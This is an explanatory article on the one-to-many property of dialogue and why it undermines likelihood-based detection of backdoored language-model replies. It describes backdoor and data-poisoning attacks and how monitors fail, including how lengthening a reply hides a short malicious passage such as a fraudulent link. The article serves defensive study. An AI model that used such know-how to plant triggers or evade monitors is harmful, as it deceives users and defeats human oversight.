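# The one-to-many problem in dialogue generation and why it undermines likelihood-based detection of anomalous responses

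## Dialogue models, backdoors and probability as an alarm

A dialogue model is a program that takes the conversation so far (the prompt) and produces the next turn (the reply). Most prompts have multiple valid replies that differ in meaning, which researchers call the one-to-many property. For example, a model trained on film subtitles might answer "What's your name?" with "John" or "David", and both are valid.

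Suppose that the model replies with an insult instead. A person would notice at once, but an automatic monitor needs something it can calculate. It could use the probability that the model computes for every reply, and raise an alarm whenever that probability is low. But "John" may also have a low probability, simply because there are so many other names.

The two names come from *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021), in which a model trained on subtitles answered "David" to "what 's your name?" and "John" to "what is your name?". Sun, Li and colleagues were studying backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that certain inputs produce offensive replies. They found that the one-to-many property makes such replies harder to detect.

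### How a model assigns a probability to a reply

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole reply y, with tokens y₁ to yₘ, given a prompt x, is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

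p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

This is the forward probability. (The formula in Sun and colleagues' paper has a summation sign where a product sign belongs, though the text describes the calculation correctly.) The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so in practice programs add up log-probabilities, one per token.

If a model gives the three tokens "I'm", "John" and the full stop probabilities of 1/2, 1/32 and 1/2, the probability of the reply "I'm John." is their product, 1/128. It is low mostly because of the name.

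The surprisal of a reply is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. "I'm John." has a surprisal of 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 bits.

Total surprisal grows with length. A reply of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a probability of about one in a million and a surprisal of 20 bits, although nothing in it is odd. Many methods therefore use the average surprisal per token, or the perplexity, which is the exponential of that average. The twenty-token reply has an average of 1 bit and a perplexity of 2¹ = 2. "I'm John." has an average of 7/3 bits and a perplexity of about 5, roughly as if the model had chosen among five equally likely tokens at each step. But averaging can hide a single very strange word in a long, otherwise ordinary reply. If one of the twenty tokens had a surprisal of 15 bits and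 the others stayed at 1, the perplexity would rise only from 2 to about 3.2.

The reply entropy H(Y|x) is the average surprisal of the replies to x, weighted by their probability, so it describes the prompt rather than any one reply. If a model always answered the name question with just a first name, chosen evenly from 32, the entropy would be 5 bits. If it answered "What's two plus two?" with "Four" 97% of the time and "Five" the other 3%, the entropy would be about 0.2 bits. The wrong answer "Five" would still have a surprisal of about 5 bits, roughly the same as "John" if that were one of the 32 names.

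### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. A feature of the input, called the trigger, sets it off. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

The usual method is data poisoning. In Sun and colleagues' formal version, the training set has a clean part, with prompts x and normal replies y, and an attacked part, with altered prompts x′ and malicious replies y′. The attacker trains the model to maximise

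λ Σ log p(y|x) + (1 − λ) Σ log p(y′|x′)

where the first sum runs over the clean pairs, the second over the attacked pairs, and λ sets the balance between them. The first term keeps the model useful and the backdoor hidden. The second term matters for detection: training on it raises the forward probability of the malicious reply whenever the trigger is present.

The simplest triggers are rare strings such as "cf" or "mb" that the attacker inserts somewhere in the prompt. Sun and colleagues also tested a particular sentence structure and particular synonyms as triggers, along with a "triggerless" attack whose poisoned examples are normal sentences with nothing foreign inserted. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes backdoors by who activates them. In the older kind, the attacker activates the backdoor to embarrass the model's provider or make the model act harmfully. In a newer kind, the trigger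 is a common word, and ordinary users unknowingly set off propaganda or misinformation.

Planting a backdoor takes fewer poisoned documents than researchers once assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed poisoned documents into the training text. Each document had a snippet of ordinary text (in some cases none), followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

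The most thorough recent review is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. They write that defences for large language models lag behind attacks, and that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. They call this a "security crisis" because the space of possible text inputs is too large to search and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They also report that hidden triggers have not been found in the wild. When researchers ran the programme's detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack. The evidence on both backdoor attacks and detectors therefore comes almost entirely from the laboratory.

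Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *BackdoorLLM* that earlier backdoor research concentrated on images and classification and left open-ended text generation underexplored. In classification, each input normally has one correct label, so the one-to-many problem hardly arises, and a defence that works on classifiers may never have been tested against it.

### What a defender has to work with

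The most direct defence would be to search the training data for poisoned pairs, but the people who need to defend a model often cannot see its data. Reese and colleagues point out that many organisations get models from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained. Limited computing power also leads users to adopt open models or outsource training, according to *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*.

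A defender with the model's files can compute the probability of any reply to any prompt, while one who reaches the model through a company's interface may get only a few token probabilities, or none. Some defenders also have clean data, meaning conversations they trust to be free of triggers, which they can use to learn what normal values look like or to train another model.

A defender has more options with a second model. The model under examination is the suspect model, and a separate one that the defender assumes does not share its backdoor is a reference model. ONION, an early defence that Sun and colleagues used as a point of comparison, uses a language model only to measure the perplexity of the prompt and find words that do not belong there, and it does not use the reply.

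The defender with the least access has only text to work with. Reese and colleagues describe one method for this case, Chain-of-Scrutiny, which prompts the model to write out its reasoning and then checks whether the reasoning supports the final output. The idea is that a backdoor links the trigger directly to the output, so the written reasoning won't support that output.

### The threshold rule

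With access to probabilities, the simplest detector is a single inequality. Flag the reply y to the prompt x if

−log p(y|x) > τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. A common variant puts the average surprisal per token on the left, which is the same as a threshold on perplexity.

The defender can choose τ from clean data, for example by computing the surprisal of each reply in a thousand clean conversations and setting τ so that only ten exceed it. The expected false-alarm rate, the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged, is then 1%. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector catches. Lowering τ raises both rates. Sun and colleagues call them the erroneously defend rate and the defend success rate, respectively, and warn against judging a defence by the second alone, since a detector can catch most attacks by flagging almost every input.

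The rule is attractive because it needs no list of forbidden words and no labelled examples of attacks, which a defender who has just downloaded a model does not have. Sun and colleagues built their malicious dialogue replies around terms from a hate-speech dictionary. A filter with the same dictionary would have caught those replies, but it would miss a backdoor that politely recommends a fraudulent website.

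The rule also requires no knowledge of the trigger. Triggers can be rare strings, grammatical patterns or topics, so guessing them in advance is unrealistic, but every successful attack must eventually affect the output. In principle, a detector that checks replies could therefore catch an attack that nobody has seen before. It also needs little extra computation, because the model has already computed the token probabilities to generate the reply.

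All of this depends on an assumption, that malicious replies are less probable than normal ones under whichever model supplies the probabilities.

### Unusual prompts, unusual replies and harmful replies

The assumption seems more natural than it is because three different things go by the name of anomaly.

ONION looks for unusual prompts, meaning ones that people seldom write. Sun and colleagues found that it worked well against inserted rare words but poorly against subtler triggers. An unusual prompt can be innocent. For example, "wats yuor naem" is improbable text, but "John" is a good reply to it. A prompt with a trigger can also look normal, as in the attacks that *ConfGuard* describes, where the trigger is a common word.

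The threshold rule measures only whether a reply is unusual, meaning that it has a low probability given its prompt. The defender wants to find anomalous replies, those that normal behaviour would not produce for the given prompt, and the rule uses low probability as a proxy.

Harm is a third matter and depends on what the reply says or causes. Anomalous replies can be harmless. *LLM Forensics* (2026), for example, examines backdoors that make a model continue English prompts in French or German, a behaviour chosen because it hurts nobody.

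Souly and colleagues studied attacks and did not test a detector, but their experiments show that improbability and harm are only loosely related. Their gibberish backdoor raised output perplexity by more than 200, when a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. A perplexity alarm would easily catch that. They also planted a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. The German is ordinary text that is odd only as a reply to an English prompt, so an alarm that scored the reply without the prompt could miss it. In a third set of experiments, they fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. When triggered, the model gives a fluent, relevant answer to the harmful request. This reply is the most dangerous of the three and the hardest to detect from its probability.

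Detection also depends on which model supplies the probabilities, because the attacker has trained the backdoored model to make the malicious reply likely. For example, a clean model might give an insult in reply to "What's your name?" a probability of one in a million, a surprisal of about 20 bits. With the trigger in the prompt, the backdoored model might give it a probability of 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. A detector that flags replies above 12 bits would catch the insult only if it used the clean model's probabilities.

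Some evidence suggests that real backdoors behave this way. Microsoft researchers who built a scanner for open models reported that a trigger sharply reduces the randomness of a poisoned model's output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). If so, unusually low surprisal might be a better warning sign than high surprisal. But the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A backdoor trained on thousands of different insults, like the one in Sun and colleagues' dialogue experiments, may spread probability over many replies, leaving each with fairly high surprisal.

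A detector can also flag a harmless reply when there is no attacker. Suppose the clean model gives the name "Ebenezer" a probability of one in 16,384, and the tokens around it 1/2 each as before. "I'm Ebenezer." then has a surprisal of 16 bits, so the same 12-bit threshold flags it along with the insult. How often a detector makes this mistake depends on how many valid replies the prompts in real conversations have, and on how evenly the model spreads its probability over them.

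## How many different replies a prompt allows

Researchers who built dialogue models encountered the one-to-many property several years before Sun and colleagues connected it with backdoors. They were bothered that the neural dialogue models of the mid-2010s, which learned from recorded conversations, tended to answer almost anything with dull phrases such as "I don't know".

Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Relevant Knowledge in Context Modeling and Response Generation*, trace discussion of the "one-to-many" problem to work from 2016 and 2017, including *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, by Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017). Others had already tried to cure the dullness by giving the model information that the prompt lacks, such as who is speaking or what the topic is, or by penalising replies that are frequent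 whatever the prompt. Zhao and colleagues argued that too many factors shape a reply for anyone to extract them all. They had their model treat the missing factors as a hidden variable z:

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x, z) p(z|x) dz

The model draws a value for a variable, z, from a distribution that depends on the prompt, then writes a reply to fit that value. A different draw can produce a reply with a different intention, even if the model picks the most probable word at each step. In one example, the answer to a question depends on the speaker's hobby, which the prompt doesn't mention, and z represents the hobby.

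They trained the model on Switchboard, a collection of 2,400 telephone conversations. Each prompt has only one recorded reply, so they took ten candidates from similar points in other conversations on the same topic. Two linguists judged whether each candidate in a sample was appropriate, and a classifier trained on their judgements sorted the rest. Prompts gained 6.69 extra replies on average, and the replies to a prompt covered an average of 4.2 dialogue acts, which are the functions of utterances, such as making a statement, answering yes or showing that one is listening. The estimate is rough, since the classifier agreed with the linguists only 71% of the time and the program that labelled dialogue acts was right 77% of the time.

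Prompts also varied a lot around that average. When one caller asked whether people in Georgia did much recycling, the other could have answered, said they didn't know, or asked to hear the question again. While a caller was explaining something about child care, the listener said "uh-huh", and few other replies would have fitted. Zhao and colleagues call these high-entropy and low-entropy contexts, though they counted dialogue acts and did not compute H(Y|x).

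A prompt can also allow several replies when the conversation has a fixed purpose. A hotel-booking system that finds several matches can sensibly recommend one or ask about the price range. In *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context*, Zhang, Ou and Yu (2019) took conversations between tourists and clerks and grouped the clerk's turns that shared the same domain, requests so far, database results and last move by the tourist. Every action that a clerk took in one such turn became an extra training example for the others in its group. They did this because a model trained on one recorded reply per prompt learns the most common action and neglects rare ones that are equally valid. Its probabilities reflect how often people took an action in the training data, not whether the action was acceptable.

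### Differences of meaning and differences of wording

Some replies differ because the prompt leaves a fact open, as "What's your name?" does. Others differ because the speakers want different things. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "How is your day?", which can get "Fantastic, thank you!" or "I asked you first". Replies also depend on topic and background knowledge. In a conversation that Li and colleagues collected about the film *The Notebook*, one person brought up *Spotlight*, a very different film with the same actress, which somebody who didn't know the cast would not have done.

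The same meaning can be worded in many ways. "A heavy downpour is happening" and "There's a strong rainfall occurring" share hardly any words, but they report the same weather. Giulianelli and colleagues distinguish this variety in wording from variety in what people are trying to communicate. The one-to-many property concerns the second kind, but a language model assigns probabilities to exact strings of tokens, so both kinds divide the probability among more strings.

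In translation, the source sentence determines what the translator has to convey, so most of the remaining freedom is in the wording. Giulianelli and colleagues found that ten people translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six ways, all with much the same meaning. In dialogue, valid replies can also differ in meaning. When a caller reports a break-in, an emergency operator could reply "Was anything stolen?" or "I will send someone right away".

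To measure the difference, Giulianelli and colleagues took datasets in which several people had responded to the same input. They calculated how much pairs of human responses differed in words, grammatical structure and meaning (using the distance between numerical representations of the sentences). They then sampled responses from a model for each task and compared their variety with that of the human responses.

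| Task | Data | Variety among people | Variety in the model's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English to German | 500 sentences, 10 added translations each | Low | Far too little |
| Text simplification | 2,000 sentences, 10 simplifications each | Low | Somewhat too little |
| Story writing | 759 prompts, 5 to 92 stories each | Low in grammar, high in words and meaning | Moderately too much |
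| Dialogue | 1,028 conversations, 5 added replies each | Highest on all three measures | Moderately too much |

Many pairs of dialogue replies had no words in common, which may be partly due to how the replies were collected. Two or three annotators wrote up to three replies each, so they could make their own replies differ, and they were told to avoid short generic answers such as "Sure". Independent people answering naturally might have repeated each other more often. Still, some prompts drew similar replies. When the last speaker said he had a business call to take, all five replies told him to go ahead.

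The dialogue model was DialoGPT, an early system that had not been trained to follow instructions. Its excess variety came mostly from fluent replies that didn't suit the prompt. For example, it replied to the man with the business call that he needed a friend instead. A model can therefore spread its probability over many replies that aren't valid.

### Scoring replies against several references

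The one-to-many property caused problems in automatic evaluation well before it did in backdoor detection. A standard way to test a dialogue model was to compare its reply with a person's reply, called the reference, and award points for shared words or similar meaning, so a good reply scored badly if it said something different from the reference.

In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) measured how much of the problem came from having only one reference. They took 1,000 test conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English dialogues, and cut them at every turn to get 6,740 prompts. A paid online worker wrote four different replies to each prompt, bringing the number of references to five, including the original. Raters found 92% of a sample of the new replies appropriate or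 very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals.

Gupta and colleagues then collected replies from four models and a person to 100 prompts, and had workers rate all 500 replies for appropriateness. They scored each reply against the original reference alone and then against whichever of the five references it matched best. They measured how well each score tracked the human ratings with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Using five references raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU-2, which counts shared words and word pairs, and from 0.11 to 0.22 for METEOR, which aligns the words of the two replies. The correlation rose for all eleven scores, but the best of them, a comparison of word representations called Vector Extrema, only went from 0.19 to 0.28, so much of the disagreement with human judgement had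 other causes.

Scoring against a single reference could also rank systems in the wrong order. On BLEU-2, human replies scored below those of three of the four models with one reference, but above all four with several. One model answered a restaurant customer's "check please" by promising to fetch the bill, and the raters gave the reply full marks. Its METEOR score was 0.05 against the single reference, which asked how everything had been, and 0.34 with the extra references.

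These scores measure resemblance to known replies, so the experiment does not test whether low probability can identify anomalous responses. The error is similar, though, because a valid reply scores lower when it differs from the known ones.

The correlations rose steeply up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight. Gupta and colleagues concluded that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough. That may be true for an average score over many prompts, but eight first names would cover only a small fraction of the answers to "What's your name?". Gupta and colleagues also note that "Would you like to dance?" allows fewer replies than "What did you do yesterday?", and suggest collecting more references for prompts like the second.

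### A dataset with five replies per prompt

Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, tried to teach the property to large language models directly. They built a dataset called o2mDial from DailyDialog, with 500 prompts for training and 100 for testing. Each prompt has five replies that differ in wording and meaning. Five language models wrote the replies, and the researchers checked them all and edited any that were incoherent or clumsy. In one example, a speaker says the airline is offering discount tickets for a honeymoon but doesn't name the destination, and the replies guess the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. Because models wrote the replies, the dataset is evidence that such variety is possible, but it provides little information about how much variety people would produce.

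In the first stage of the method, a model writes five different replies to the prompt. Lee and colleagues compared several ways to do this, including putting examples in the instructions, additional training on o2mDial, and prompt chaining, which asks for one reply at a time and shows the model its earlier replies so that it can avoid repeating them. In the second stage, a separate model picks the reply that people are likely to prefer. Its training data came from annotators who compared all ten pairs of replies to each prompt and marked the reply in each pair that they would rather hear from a conversation partner.

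Readers usually preferred the selected reply to the same model's ordinary reply. With TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the selected reply won 85% of comparisons and lost 6%. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it won 50% and lost 17%. Some of the gain came from selection alone, since the larger model's selected reply also beat a random one from the same set by 51% to 25%.

The comparison with plain repeated sampling is more relevant to detection. Lee and colleagues asked each model the same question five times and had readers count how many different meanings the five answers had.

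| Model | Repeated sampling | Prompt chaining |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 1.89 of 5 | 3.70 of 5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.33 of 5 | 4.58 of 5 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 2.67 of 5 | 4.66 of 5 |

The extra replies were no less coherent than the repeated ones. The models could produce four or five sensible replies to a typical prompt, but gave most of them little probability unless instructed to look for alternatives. Sampling used a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, so sampling from the unaltered probabilities would probably have produced somewhat more variety.

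### Many prompts, one reply

One reply can also suit many prompts. Zhang and colleagues point out that "I don't know" can be a valid reply to any question, and "uh-huh" suits almost any point in a story. The mapping between prompts and replies in ordinary dialogue is therefore many-to-many.

*Modeling Complex Dialogue Mappings via Sentence Semantic Segmentation Guided Conditional Variational Auto-Encoder* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2022; a different group from the one that studied backdoors) reports how often both patterns occur in two collections of film dialogue. In CornellMovie, 4.18% of the data was one-to-many and 6.11% many-to-one. In OpenSubtitles, the shares were 4.79% and 4.31%. A collection can only reveal that a prompt has several replies if the prompt, or something very close to it, occurs more than once. The low shares therefore reflect how rarely film characters repeat each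 other's lines more than how many replies would have been valid. Gupta and colleagues' workers wrote four further replies for every prompt they saw, which is consistent with the claim that most prompts have several valid replies.

Earlier researchers often treated such pairs as noise and removed them before training. When Sun, Feng and colleagues did this, the replies matched the references better but were less varied. On CornellMovie, the BLEU score rose from 0.157 to 0.192, while the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.033 to 0.028. They explain that several replies to one prompt make it harder for a model to learn which reply fits, so it may produce incoherent ones. They add that when one reply follows many prompts, it makes up a large part of the training data, so the model raises its probability for every prompt.

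A bland reply can therefore have low surprisal after almost any question, even one that needed a proper answer. It also carries little information about its prompt, which is a problem for methods based on backward probability.

### How narrow current models are

Unlike DialoGPT, today's chatbots go through instruction tuning after learning to predict text. This trains them on requests paired with good answers, and it is often followed by training on people's preferences. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this additional training makes their replies much more alike.

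*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) is the easiest of them to interpret. It gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and asked for one-word answers. "Oak" made up 95% of all answers to the tree prompt. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer took at least 80%, and in the median category the top answer took 58%. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Psychologists have recorded what people name in 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of those.

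"Oak" was just as dominant when models could answer at any length, so the one-word format doesn't seem to be responsible. The models also don't simply repeat the most common words. The top answer averaged 63% of the total, but it would have averaged 12% if the models had picked among the answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text. Parikh also followed three families of open models through each stage of training and found that training on example answers caused the largest single shift towards the common answers.

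Evidence from longer replies is harder to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models give similar replies. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). In one prominent example, the original study described metaphors about time as collapsing into two clusters, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas passed the original study's threshold for similarity, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other anyway. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared stories by small models with 2,650 stories by people and found that instruction tuning had reduced the variety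 of the models' stories.

The models may retain information about the alternatives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that tuned models could describe how answers ought to be distributed but failed to produce them in those proportions. It traced the failure to instruction tuning by comparing models before and after it. On five open-ended survey tasks, paraphrasing the question from one call to the next raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98 nats (about 1.4 bits), while superficial changes that did not rephrase the question raised it by only 0.01 nats. The probabilities after one phrasing therefore left out answers that the same model would give to a slightly different one.

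A detector that relies on a model's probabilities can therefore underestimate how many replies are valid. Suppose a model answers "Name a tree" with "oak" 95% of the time and divides the other 5% evenly among a hundred other trees. "Birch" then has a probability of 0.05% and a surprisal of about 11 bits. The reply entropy is about 0.6 bits, whereas an even choice among all 101 trees would give 6.7 bits. The low entropy makes the prompt look nearly as narrow as "What's two plus two?", and "birch" looks far more suspicious than the wrong answer "Five", which had a surprisal of 5 bits.

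## Why forward probability confuses valid replies with anomalous ones

The mistake about "birch" occurred partly because the model gave "oak" far too much probability. But the same mistake can occur when a model's probabilities are reasonable, as two invented prompts show.

Suppose prompt A is "What is the capital of France?" The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and each of ten wrong cities 0.01. Prompt B is "What did you do at the weekend?" The model gives each of 1,000 valid replies a probability of 0.00095 and each of 10,000 anomalous ones 0.000005. Assume all the replies are equally long, so averaging over tokens would not change their ranking.

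| Prompt | Surprisal of a valid reply | Surprisal of an anomalous reply |
|---|---|---|
| A: capital of France | 0.15 bits | 6.6 bits |
| B: what did you do at the weekend? | 10.0 bits | 17.6 bits |

The threshold has to be below 6.6 bits to catch the wrong answers to A, but any threshold that low flags every valid reply to B. A threshold of 12 bits makes no errors on B but misses every wrong answer to A.

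Choosing the threshold from clean data doesn't help. Suppose the defender accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 2% of the clean conversations contain prompts like B while the rest resemble A. The threshold then has to be above 10 bits, so a small share of open prompts makes the detector useless on all the narrow ones.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random anomalous reply above a random normal one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On either prompt alone, surprisal has an AUROC of 1. If each prompt supplies half of the normal replies and half of the anomalous ones, the AUROC is 0.75, because wrong answers to A have lower surprisal than valid replies to B. If all the anomalous replies are answers to A, it drops to 0.5. If, in addition, 90% of the normal replies are answers to B, it drops to 0.1. Only the mix of prompts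 differs between these cases, so an AUROC measured on one collection of conversations may not apply to another.

Forward probability ranks the replies to each prompt correctly, so a program that picks the most probable of several replies to the same prompt would avoid this problem. But a monitor usually has only one reply per prompt, and it compares that reply's probability with a threshold derived from other prompts.

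### Splitting surprisal into entropy and divergence

Some short algebra explains the failure. Let p be the probabilities that the model gives to the replies to one prompt, and let q be the distribution that the replies really come from. That could be people answering normally or an attacker's collection of insults. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log₂ [q(y) / p(y)]

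where the sum runs over all replies y. It is the average extra surprisal that results from the model's probabilities differing from the real ones. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q includes a reply to which the model gives a probability of zero.

For a single reply,

log₂ [1 / p(y)] = log₂ [1 / q(y)] + log₂ [q(y) / p(y)]

because q(y) cancels on the right. Averaging both sides over the replies that q produces gives

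expected surprisal = H(q) + D(q‖p)

The first term is the entropy of the incoming replies, and the second measures how badly the model's probabilities fit them.

This result was already a well-known justification for the usual way of training models. The entropy of the training data is fixed, so raising the average log-probability of that data always reduces the divergence. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) pointed out that the entropy is no longer fixed when the model scores data from other distributions. The paper is about image models, but the algebra holds for any distribution, including the distribution of replies to a single prompt.

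For the invented prompts, let q be an even choice among the replies in each group. The two terms are then:

| Replies | Entropy | Divergence | Expected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, to A | 0 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Wrong, to A | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Valid, to B | 9.97 bits | 0.07 bits | 10.04 bits |
| Odd, to B | 13.29 bits | 4.32 bits | 17.61 bits |

The divergence separates the groups well, at below 0.2 bits for both sets of valid replies and above 3 bits for both sets of anomalous ones. Adding the entropy hides this difference. A detector can't use the divergence alone, because a single reply has a surprisal but no distribution of its own. Some later methods try to remove the entropy by subtracting an estimate of it or by comparing two models' probabilities.

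Since divergence is never negative, the average surprisal of normal replies can't be lower than their entropy. If people choose evenly among 1,000 replies to B, the average will be at least 9.97 bits under any model. A better model can make anomalous replies less probable, but it can't make the valid replies to an open prompt as probable, on average, as "Paris".

### Evidence from image models

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem wanted to explain why a model can give higher probabilities to out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data unlike what it was trained on. Image models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of the same kind. Models trained on house numbers did not give higher probabilities to CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers are simpler pictures and presumably have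 lower entropy, so they can have lower surprisal even though the CIFAR-10 model fits them worse. The wrong answers to A in the invented example correspond to the house numbers.

The reversal can hold on average without holding in most cases if individual cases vary widely. In a passage added after publication, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore worked out when it affects most cases. They pick one normal and one anomalous item at random and subtract the anomalous item's surprisal from the normal one's. If this difference has a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that the normal item looks more suspicious is at least 1 − σ²/μ². With a mean of 6 bits and a standard deviation of 2 bits, that probability is at least 8/9, or about 89%.

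Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the idea by changing the entropy rather than measuring it, since entropy is hard to estimate for images. They trained an image model on the photographs and added random noise only to the house numbers, which raised their entropy. Detection by surprisal was poor with very little noise, but the AUROC rose steadily to nearly 1 as they added more.

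The result fits the entropy explanation, but the noise also made the house numbers less like the training data, which may also have increased the divergence. Kim and Yoon point to earlier work in which simplifying the unfamiliar images, for example by reducing each to a constant image, made the reversal worse. This suggests that the loss of recognisable content did not cause the result.

In another experiment, the researchers discarded the images and had the model score pure noise. The noise was stronger for images that bore little resemblance to the training images. Detection worked about as well as when they added the noise to the image itself. An image's content could affect its score only through the strength of the noise, so the model's probabilities depended mostly on entropy. This is strong evidence about image models of this kind, but nobody has established that language models behave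 the same way.

### Many wordings for one meaning

Differences of meaning and differences of wording both add to the entropy of the replies to a prompt, and the chain rule for entropy separates them:

entropy of the exact strings = entropy of the meanings + average entropy of the wordings of each meaning

(This assumes that each string has only one meaning.) The second term on the right can be large even when only one meaning is valid.

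*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studies how different strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed amount of probability, and how this affects multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a language model gives most of the probability for that idea to "bathtub", which is not an option. "Puddle" may then be the most probable of the four options.

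Similarly, GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but chose "Canada" when the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", a rarer name for the same country.

Suppose that people can word each of the 1,000 valid replies to B in 16 equally likely ways. Each wording then has a sixteenth of the reply's original probability, so its surprisal rises by 4 bits to 14.0. The 12-bit threshold, which worked perfectly on B, would flag every valid reply. With 256 wordings per reply, the surprisal would rise to 18.0 bits, above the 17.6 bits of an odd reply with only one wording. Valid replies would then rank as more anomalous than the odd reply to the same prompt, an error that differences in entropy between prompts cannot cause by themselves.

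Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) asked in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* how often this competition changes a model's answer. An exact measurement would have required a list of every synonym of every option, so they worked out an upper limit. The probability left over after adding up the listed options is the most that synonyms could have taken. If the model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.1 is left. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach just 0.45 and still lose.

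They found that the competition almost disappears when the prompt includes the options. With two worked examples added and models trained to follow instructions, it could have affected at most 5% of the answers in each of three datasets. This is reassuring for multiple-choice tests, but a monitor for open conversation has no list of options to put in the prompt. For prompt B, the upper limit can't rule out an effect from competition, because the two most probable replies each have a probability of 0.00095 and more than 99% of the probability lies outside them.

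### Averages that hide short passages

Averaging surprisal over the tokens of a reply can help considerably. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the right continuation of a passage. But accuracy fell from 73.5% to 67.0% on an easy set of school science questions.

Averaging over tokens could also help by chance with prompts A and B. If replies to B are eight tokens long and replies to A are one token long, the valid replies to B average 1.3 bits per token and the odd ones 2.2 bits. The wrong answers to A still have 6.6 bits, so a threshold of 2 bits per token would classify everything correctly. But this depends on open prompts getting longer replies, and the usual answer to an open prompt like "What's your name?" is very short.

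The longer the reply, the better averaging hides a short malicious passage. If k tokens of an n-token reply have a surprisal of s bits each and the rest have b bits, the average is

b + (k/n)(s − b)

Averaging over tokens weights a malicious passage by its share of the reply's length. Suppose a backdoor inserts a five-token link to a fraudulent website, each token at 12 bits, into a reply whose other tokens have 1 bit each. The average is 3.75 bits in a 20-token reply but less than 1.3 bits in a 200-token reply, which could easily be within the normal range. An attacker who knows about the detector can lower the average by making the reply longer.

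A detector could score a reply by its few most surprising tokens instead of the average over all tokens. This would flag the link, but also unusual names, such as "Ebenezer" at 14 bits. Even an otherwise predictable sentence can have many valid continuations where a name, place or number appears, so the one-to-many problem recurs within a single sentence.

### Which model supplies the probabilities

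The difficulties so far arise even with a clean model. A backdoored model adds another, because its training has made the malicious replies likely. The expected surprisal of a malicious reply is the entropy of the malicious replies plus the divergence between their distribution and the model's. The attacker's data fix the entropy, so training can lower the surprisal only by reducing the divergence, which is the term that made anomalous replies stand out. If the attack succeeds completely, the divergence is close to zero and the expected surprisal is just the entropy.

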